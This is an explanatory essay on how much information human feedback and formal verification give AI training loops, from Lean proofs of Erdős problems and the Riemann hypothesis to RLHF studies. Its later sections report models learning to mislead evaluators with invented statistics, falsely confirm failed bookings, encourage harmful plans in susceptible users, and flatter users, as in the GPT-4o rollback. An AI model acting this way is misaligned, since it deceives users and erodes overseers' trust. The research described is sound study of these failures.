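The amount a decision reveals about people can be far below these ceilings. Suppose 30% of a model's code suggestions work, the rest are plainly broken, and users accept exactly the ones that work. Each decision has 0.88 bits of entropy, but anyone who runs the code can predict it. The decision channel therefore carries no information about people, as with a proof checker. It carries some only when people decide for reasons that the task and the candidate don't determine.

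Noise lowers the figure too. Jeon and colleagues model a person as choosing from a set of options, in which the probability of an option is proportional to

exp(β · r)

Here r is how much the option is worth to the person, and β is how reliably they pick the better one. When β is zero the choice is random, and when it is very large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options, this is the formula used to train judges on comparisons. If β times the difference in value is 1.39, the person picks the better option 80% of the time.

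Suppose the owner reviews a candidate that adds vouchers up. She is equally likely to want that or not, so the uncertainty about her rule is one bit before she decides. Her decision matches her purpose 80% of the time. The remaining 20% chance of error leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the decision carries 0.28 bits. At 90% reliability it would carry 0.53 bits, and at 60% only 0.03. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026), which studies how to choose among a model's answers when checking is limited, uses the same formula for noisy checks.

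Unbalanced decisions carry even less. If the owner's decisions match her purpose 80% of the time but she accepts only 30% of candidates, each decision carries 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16 bits, less than a fifth of the ceiling in the table.

One real measurement is close to the 80% example. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and almost nothing about how much closer it was. Response time carried a further 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task has a correct answer, so the results may differ for choices that depend on taste. Xing recommends recording how long annotators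 take, which would cost companies little.

Asking a richer question is another way to get more from each decision. *Beyond Labels* (2026) describes a system that learns to classify words as positive or negative from people's answers. Labelling one word takes a person about 4.4 seconds and gives at most one bit. Picking one word from a list of four and labelling it takes about 6.5 seconds and gives up to three bits. To reach 75% accuracy, the system needed 1,310 answers to the simpler question or 468 to the richer one. By these figures, the richer question would cut the person's working time from about 95 minutes to 51.

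### Why a million decisions carry less than a million times as much

By the chain rule, each decision contributes only the information that the earlier ones didn't provide. These contributions add up in full only if each decision is about something the earlier ones left open. If they all concern the same purpose, each contributes less than the one before.

Suppose several of the owner's staff review the candidate. Each reviewer's decision matches the owner's voucher rule 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

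| Number of decisions | Bits about the voucher rule | Bits if they simply added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

The rule has only one bit of uncertainty, so a million decisions about it can't carry more than one bit.

Shared mistakes reduce the total further. Suppose the staff all follow a manager who had an 80% chance of understanding the owner correctly. By the data-processing inequality, their decisions together carry at most the manager's 0.28 bits, however many staff there are. Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining several kinds of feedback assumes that each choice is independent of the others once the person's wishes are known. Engineers who use it on decisions like the staff's will be much too confident in the result.

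Habit has a similar effect. If a programmer accepts half of all suggestions but repeats her previous decision 90% of the time, each new decision has an entropy of 0.47 bits once the previous one is known. A million such decisions can therefore carry at most about 470,000 bits, rather than a million, before allowing for noise.

When purposes are unrelated, as with different customers' tastes in portraits, the information from each decision adds up in full, but learning one customer's purpose doesn't help the model serve the next. A loop gets better at serving new people by learning what their purposes have in common, and repeated decisions give redundant information about this shared part. Cursor Tab's 400 million requests a day therefore provide far fewer than 400 million separate lessons about programmers.

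### What the bit counts leave out

The decision channel is the part of a decision's entropy that reflects the person's purposes rather than unrelated factors such as haste, habit and chance. Nobody can tell the two apart from the label alone. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches their projects had once merged, which suggests how much decisions on the same work can vary.

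Xing builds this into a formula for choices between two outputs:

log-odds of choosing the second output = η + β · Δ

Here Δ is how much better the second output would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η covers habits such as preferring a familiar format. When β and η are both zero, people choose each output half the time. The labels then have the maximum entropy of one bit but carry no information about which output is better. People would also split evenly if the two outputs were equally good, so the labels look the same in both cases. When attention is low, the information per label falls with the square of β, so at a tenth of the attention a company would need about a hundred times as many labels to learn which output is better. Low attention is likely when a fluent answer contains a subtle error, which matters a great deal but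 is hard to notice.

Bits also don't measure importance. Mao and colleagues note that one bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. In the shop, the rounding rule and the voucher rule count for one bit each, but getting the voucher rule wrong could cost the owner far more money.

Information in the training data may also not end up in the model, and models differ in how much they learn even from identical training. Mao and colleagues worked with OLMo, an openly released language model whose developers publish copies saved at different points in training. Two of these copies each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

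A model can also improve when its rewards carry no information. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the correct rewards with coin tosses, which they proved contain no information about which answers are right. One OLMo copy, saved shortly after its developers began adding more specialised training data, gained an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs from a starting score of 13.5%, though four of the runs produced most of that gain. Some later copies got worse with random rewards. The added data included similar arithmetic problems, so the random rewards probably brought out a skill that the model already had. A rise in a model's score after training is therefore poor evidence of how much information its filter conveyed, about correctness or about people.

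## Is a verified proof what people wanted?

A proof that Lean accepts is a correct proof of its formal statement. A mathematician who asked for the proof usually also wants the statement to express her question, the argument to teach her something, and the theorem to be worth having. Lean checks none of this, and since 2025 AI systems have produced enough accepted proofs to show what can go wrong on each point.

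### Correct proofs of the wrong question

Many of the documented cases involve problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, and volunteers have translated many into Lean.

In November 2025, Aristotle, a Lean prover made by the company Harmonic, proved the easier of two versions of Erdős Problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean discussion forum whether the proof was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked the harder version in a 1996 paper and the easier one in two collections from 1997. The later wording left out a condition, and without it the problem follows from a known result called Brown's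 criterion. Bloom put Aristotle's short proof at the level of a competition problem, and speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997.

Problem 728 asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·k!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The original wording required a and b to be larger than a fraction ε of n but set no upper limit on the gap. This allows a trivial answer for any ε below 1. If a and b both equal n, then k also equals n, and n!·n! divides itself.

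On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one version of the problem. Aristotle had produced it from an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), people on the website's forum pointed out that the problem was vague, agreed on what Erdős had probably meant, and decided that Barreto had only a partial result, although Lean had accepted the proof. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a proof of the version they had chosen, which Lean also accepted. In the final theorem, k lies between two multiples of log n, and a and b stay some way below n, which excludes the trivial answer.

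Provers have also exposed bad statements by disproving them. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. On 236 statements marked as open problems, the system settled eight and also found several misformalizations by writing short disproofs. One was a disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved in the early 2000s, so the formal statement had to be wrong.

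These statements came from a collection led by Google DeepMind and described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). The collection holds 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. The table shows some of the errors people have found in it.

| Problem | What was wrong | What exposed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős 128 | The source wrote "subgraph" where it meant "induced subgraph", which keeps every edge between the chosen points | Comments on Bloom's website showed that the literal problem was trivial | The statement now covers only induced subgraphs |
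| Erdős 918 | One source required exactly ℵ₀ colours (the smallest infinite number) where another allowed at most ℵ₀ | Comments on the website and AlphaProof supplied trivial solutions | The statement now says "at most" |
| Erdős 978 | The source left out several conditions, including that k is not a power of two | Repeated attempts to formalize the problem | The informal problem now includes the conditions |
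| Poincaré conjecture | The Lean version lacked a hypothesis | h1 disproved it | Maintainers have fixed most of the errors h1 found |

In Problem 918, a difference of one symbol changes the question. The problem asks for a very large graph in which every subgraph of a certain size needs either exactly ℵ₀ colours or at most ℵ₀, depending on the reading. No graph could satisfy "exactly ℵ₀", because a subgraph can leave out all the edges and then needs only one colour. The two readings come from two papers that Erdős published a year apart.

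### Where the errors come from

*Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that its maintainers fixed. In 140 of them (48%), the person translating the problem copied it wrongly, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. Another 103 (35%) came from how Lean treats ordinary symbols. Division of natural numbers rounds down in Lean, so 1 / 2 × 2 equals 0 unless the author asks for fractions. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean also counts the infinitely many zero coefficients above the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition.

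Nine more cases were slips in Lean's syntax. The remaining 39, about 13%, came from the source, not the translator. In 23, the original text relied on conventions that specialists take for granted. Fifteen were errors introduced as people repeated the problem, and one, in Problem 728, was a mathematical mistake in the original. A perfect translator would have reproduced all 39 in Lean. Correcting them required somebody to work out what the mathematician had meant.

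The 291 cases include only errors that somebody found. An audit of 100 statements from the collection, many of them solved problems or simple checks, found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. People with Lean expertise and relevant mathematical knowledge review every contribution, so careful readers missed these errors. AlphaProof's automatic translator, which had no such review, got more than a third of its olympiad problems wrong.

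An error in a benchmark problem can lower a prover's score by making the problem unprovable, or raise it by making the problem easier. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that a missing pair of parentheses made one problem in the miniF2F benchmark unprovable, while three added hypotheses made a 1990 competition problem easier than the one the contestants faced.

Provers are now among the best tools for finding these mistakes. The maintainers run AlphaProof on new contributions and on the existing collection, and when they inspect its proofs and disproofs by hand, they mostly find misformalizations. When a system claims to have solved an open conjecture, they recheck the statement before counting it as solved. The verifier's output prompts human judgement, which works because a surprisingly short proof of a famous problem makes people suspicious. A subtle weakening of an obscure problem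 is less likely to attract attention.

### A statement written before the proof

The safest arrangement is for people to write and check the formal statement before any prover attempts it. Mathlib has such a statement for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The conjecture has consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formalized this statement.

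On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's Claude model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in it. Their joint statement, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), rests on four findings:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib.
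2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel, had accepted the exported proof.

The third check addresses the gap that caused trouble for the Erdős problems. The community wrote a short file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and the tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem. A person therefore has to read only a few lines and the definitions behind them, and programs can check the other 17 million lines.

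The fourth check guards against faults in Lean, whose kernel has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled and the tools matched all five main theorems, which also cover a family of related functions. On 22 November a few repeat checks were still running, and the completed ones had found no errors.

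On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced a follow-up result extending the method to further functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the result's Lean code compiles but relies on three external axioms standing for published theorems. Somebody still had to confirm that the axioms match those theorems. If an axiom is slightly stronger than the theorem it stands for, Lean will accept whatever follows from it.

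### A proof that nobody had read

At ten seconds per line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read 17 million lines, not counting time to understand them. Alpöge published no written version. He first put its length at 250,000 pages and later said the figure was a joke, though he conceded that the code contained a lot of rubbish.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions, also written with Claude. Excluding comments and blank lines, the compact one has about 76,000 lines and the one designed for reading has about 300,000. With comments and blank lines included, the totals are 113,000 and 477,000, according to heise online's *Riemann hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and his tools found no errors.

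These versions are still programs. Rubinstein has also been writing an account of the mathematics with help from several AI systems. It presents the central argument in 15 steps and shows how the proof connects prime numbers with elliptic curves, a topic from another part of number theory. The second version, dated 22 November, had 265 pages and was incomplete because several intermediate results still lacked a proof that researchers could readily follow. Root.cz describes two fuller accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, to which AI contributed heavily. At the end of November, no independent reviewer had worked through either completely.

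Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he says understanding the proof could let mathematicians build new areas and make new conjectures. He expects them to shorten the argument to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. Verification in Lean is also not enough to win the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for a solution, which requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

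Sothanaphan completed a smaller example of the same task for Problem 728. Boris Alexeev first ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn the shorter Lean proof into ordinary mathematics, rewrote much of the text himself and checked every step by hand. He added a survey of related results, which showed that the approach resembled earlier work by Erdős and by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. This let other mathematicians see where the proof came from and how far its method could go, though it didn't change the theorem or make it more certain.

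### What training for correctness does to checking

The Riemann proof raises the question of whether loops that reward only correctness push models towards work that people can't follow. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) found this effect on much easier material, in a language model trained on school word problems. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model's solutions became more accurate but harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

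To address this, the team set up a game between a large model and a small one. They trained the small model as a judge to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model played two roles, and in both it was rewarded for solutions that the judge rated highly. The solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The team then trained the judge on the new solutions, including the misleading ones, and repeated the process for several rounds.

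Over the course of training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training involved only the small judge. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones, so training also produced a model better at misleading them. The model trained to be both correct and easy to check gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone.

The experiment used school word problems, which are far from research mathematics, and it measured whether people could judge a solution quickly, not whether they learned from it. Its logic still applies to provers that use Lean. Kirchner and colleagues got clearer solutions because a weak judge had to follow them, and AlphaProof's training included no such requirement.

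### Turning "better" into a number

One response is to keep Lean as the check on correctness and add a score for quality. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) measures quality by length. Its model receives a valid Lean proof and writes shorter versions, and Lean rejects any that no longer prove the same statement. The model trains on the successful simplifications through expert iteration and reinforcement learning. Given a new proof, it repeatedly shortens its own output. The system shortened the proofs of leading provers by 87% on miniF2F, 57% on a set of Putnam problems and 49% on a set of proofs from the 2025 IMO. The shorter proofs also ran faster in Lean, and a prover trained on them improved.

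ImProver, which Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues presented in 2024, rewrites proofs to improve a metric the user selects, such as length or the share of steps that state an intermediate result explicitly. Stating these results is meant to make a proof easier to follow, because readers can see what has been established so far. ImProver 2 continues this work.

Length is a sensible metric for removing waste, and the original Riemann proof contained a lot of it. But the shortest proof is often a poor explanation. For example, Mathlib already contains the fact that 2ab is never larger than a² + b², so the shortest proof is a reference to the library by name. A longer proof starts from the fact that (a − b)² can't be negative and multiplies out the square. The longer proof shows why the fact is true, but a system that minimizes length will replace it with the reference.

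The two new versions of the Riemann proof also suggest that length does not measure readability. Sernau and colleagues used the same theorems and model for both, and the version written for readability was about four times as long as the one written for compactness. This is only one proof, however, and it reflects their idea of what readers need. No published study has compared how well mathematicians understand the two versions.

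Counting stated intermediate results comes closer to what a reader wants, but a system can raise that count without explaining anything. If two of a proof's ten steps state a result, adding five pointless statements, such as 1 + 1 = 2, raises the share from 20% to 47%. Lean accepts all of them because they are true. A loop that trained on this score would need a rule against padding, and probably more rules after that, as with the scoring programs for AlphaEvolve.

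Within days of the proof of Problem 728, AI systems solved Problems 729 and 401, and people noticed that modified forms of the same argument could settle them. Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem that covers all three. Pomerance, whom forum participants had asked about the proof, wrote a note that extended his own earlier method and reached very similar results. For many mathematicians, a good proof is one that can be reused in this way. Neither metric would reward this reuse, because each is computed from the text of a single proof.

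### Which theorems are worth proving

A faithful, readable proof can still answer a question few people care about. Anthropic has also produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians have known to be true since the 1990s. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. Buzzard, who leads a community project to formalize the same theorem and holds a five-year grant for it, compiled the code himself, but he says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

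His comments on Problem 124 suggest he would value new definitions in Mathlib more. He argued then that Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state important problems in modern research. For example, it had elliptic curves but lacked both of the quantities that are equal under the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. A prover can't attempt a conjecture until somebody has defined its terms. Mathlib's coverage also affects which problems AI systems practise on. More than half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* belong to number theory and combinatorics, partly because Mathlib covers these fields well.

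Being open is weak evidence that a problem is important. Bloom noted that many Erdős problems will turn out to be easy or unimportant, and may have stayed unsolved because nobody had looked at them for decades. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, similarly notes that an obscure problem isn't necessarily difficult. A system that settles many open problems may therefore have worked mostly on questions that mathematicians had neglected.

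For now, people supply this judgement when they choose the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an Epoch AI benchmark of 68 problems that Bloom selected from 652 open ones for their mathematical interest and difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. Lean verifies the proofs, but a system can't learn from the results why Bloom preferred those 68 to the other 584. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regard difficulty and importance as often subjective, so they propose to let visitors vote on how hard and how significant each conjecture seems, and whether they believe it is true.

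## What does human acceptance reward besides what people want?

People can judge things that Lean can't, such as whether a theorem is interesting, but they also approve wrong answers. A reviewer accepts an output if it looks right in the time they spend on it. A loop that trains on these decisions rewards both being right and appearing right, and the acceptance label doesn't distinguish the two.

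For questions with a correct answer, a little algebra shows when appearances matter most. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that people accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. The overall acceptance rate is

pt + (1 − p)f

Training can raise the acceptance rate by raising p or f. If people accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, raising p by 10 points adds 4 points to the rate. Making wrong answers more convincing, so that people accept 50% of them, adds 1 point if the generator is right 90% of the time and 8 points if it is right 20% of the time. Persuasion therefore raises acceptance most on hard problems, which people also find hardest to check. A sound proof checker keeps f at zero however the proof is written, so training can raise the rate only by raising p.

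Composer learned to avoid bad scores because of gaps in the reward that Cursor's engineers wrote. With a human filter, gaps can also come from what people don't notice or don't know.

### Evaluators who became worse at spotting errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on a learned judge's scores. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether each was correct.

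The team trained the first model with two different judges, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

The team then recruited 35 freelancers and 10 students to evaluate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

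| Measure | Passages, Chatbot Arena judge | Passages, task-specific judge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The trained passage model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness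 instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The results for passages now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the model had seen only a short piece of each passage during training, and that in 86–88% of cases this piece didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The judges hadn't seen the passage at all. So p in the formula could hardly rise, and persuasion was almost the only way to gain reward.

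Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model, the Chatbot Arena judge, and full passages for both. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the newer model or other changes to the setup must explain part of the difference.

Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the judge imitates people who have no time to check it. Their critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The critics also found cropped text in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of that result. Wen and colleagues' experiment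 is therefore good evidence of what happens when evaluators can't check an answer, but it doesn't show how often that happens in commercial training.

### Users who are easy to please

A paid rater is usually anonymous to the model, but a user's messages can reveal a great deal about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model might learn from such information in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training made replies with very positive ratings more likely and those with very negative ratings less likely.

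The conversations covered four situations, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds.

| Situation | What earned positive ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the failure | Falsely confirm the booking or discourage the trip |
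| A user is unsure whether to try something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the dangers |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the users in the first situation respond this way, while the others gave low ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, but adapting to clues in the conversation won approval from both groups. The background text for susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent, but the model also learned to target them without those hints.

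Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Williams and colleagues also mixed safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores.

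The simulated users were language models prompted to respond in these ways by the researchers, who call the setup for the third situation unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a loop can learn from such feedback, but not how common the feedback is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some evidence from real users. Conversations that could disempower people, by weakening their judgement or their control over their lives, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general, at least in the short term.

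### What newer studies say about the cause

Studies from late 2026 suggest that people do prefer agreement, but less strongly and less uniformly than the early experiments implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI replies. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user and assessed whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human reviewers' verdicts about 92% of the time.

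| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

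In all three datasets, ties were the most common result, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. The last column is the most worrying, but its results differ greatly between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, users clearly preferred replies that went along with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while the annotators in five countries slightly preferred the opposite. A company's choice of whom to ask, and how, therefore affects how much flattery its loop rewards.

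Judging rubrics and user profiles can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with rubrics that played those values down. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before their question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

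Much of the sycophancy may also predate any training on people's choices. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of openly documented models after each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, sycophancy scores had reached at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise after instruction tuning came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when one model's rate of agreeing with users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5%.

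The models in that study have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none learned from the reactions of millions of live users. The findings are evidence that human feedback doesn't cause all sycophancy, but they don't show how much a feedback loop like ChatGPT's can add.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked people to use GPT-5.4-mini directly. They tested four versions of the model. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, two versions had instructions that set different levels of agreeableness, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer, the objective version still ended with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable version.

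In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. A loop that trained on these ratings would move away from the version that best resisted pressure. In the second study, 198 people used the versions for feedback on their emails, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Their instructions also changed both the model's tone and how often it agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

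### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o that it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

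OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the next day. It said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

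Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while two new signals score the flattering reply higher by 0.3 and 0.2. The honest reply still wins if either new signal is added alone, but it loses by 0.1 if both are added. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

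The company's checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If people approve of flattery, they will approve of it in the trial as well as in training.

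Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The company now says it will block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, and it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Information about people and information about their purposes

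The loops in these cases learned that people respond well to things they didn't want from the system. An invented statistic is reassuring, a confirmed booking pleases someone who can't see the error, and a lonely or dependent user may welcome bad advice.

The chain rule from the earlier section can separate the two kinds of information. As before, G is the person's purposes, S the task, C the candidate and A the decision. Let W stand for the person's weaknesses, such as trusting confident writing or enjoying praise. The entropy of the decision then splits into three parts:

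H(A|S,C) = I(A;G|S,C) + I(A;W|S,C,G) + H(A|S,C,G,W)

The first part is information about purposes, the second is information about weaknesses, and the third is chance. For example, suppose a company already knows that all its users want an honest opinion of their business plans, and its model replies with empty praise. Half the users enjoy praise enough to approve of the reply, and half reject it. Each decision carries one bit of information, all of it about whether that user is susceptible to praise.

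Collecting more labels reduces random error but not the effect of weaknesses that people share. If people accept 80% of honest answers and 85% of wrong answers with invented statistics, a million more decisions will only provide stronger evidence that invented statistics raise acceptance. Distinguishing what people want from what they accept because of these weaknesses requires different evidence about the same output, such as evidence from the user at a later time or from someone who knows more or has better tools.

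### Asking after the consequences

One remedy is to ask people for feedback after they have seen how an output turned out. *RLHS* (2025) shows an evaluator a simulated outcome of following the model's advice before the evaluator rates that advice. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way served users' interests better than models given standard training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. Approval and benefit therefore don't have to conflict if people know the consequences when they judge.

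The person in the booking example would withdraw their approval after learning there was no ticket. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the codebase is a milder form of the same idea. But a simulation has to predict the outcome correctly, and the *RLHS* paper acknowledges that complex, multi-stage situations would need a more adaptive method than its own.

Delaying the rating also helps only if the harm appears before the user rates. In Williams and colleagues' third situation, users rated the model after taking a risk and having a good experience, which trained the model to encourage risks. After its rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But a user who has come to depend on flattery may stay satisfied, particularly if people's preferences shift as they use the system.

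### Helping the evaluator

Another remedy is to give evaluators more information or better tools. The strongest evidence comes from Chandna and colleagues' repeat of the passage experiment, in which accuracy rose to 72% once the model and its judge could both read the full text. Wen and colleagues list other help researchers have tried, such as breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, AI-written critiques, and debate between AIs. They note that most of this research has not tested whether the help works against errors that mislead people.

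Using an AI judge to screen people's approvals is a cheaper safeguard, but the evidence for it is mixed. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it considered harmful before training. This often reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it. In the booking scenario, the filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

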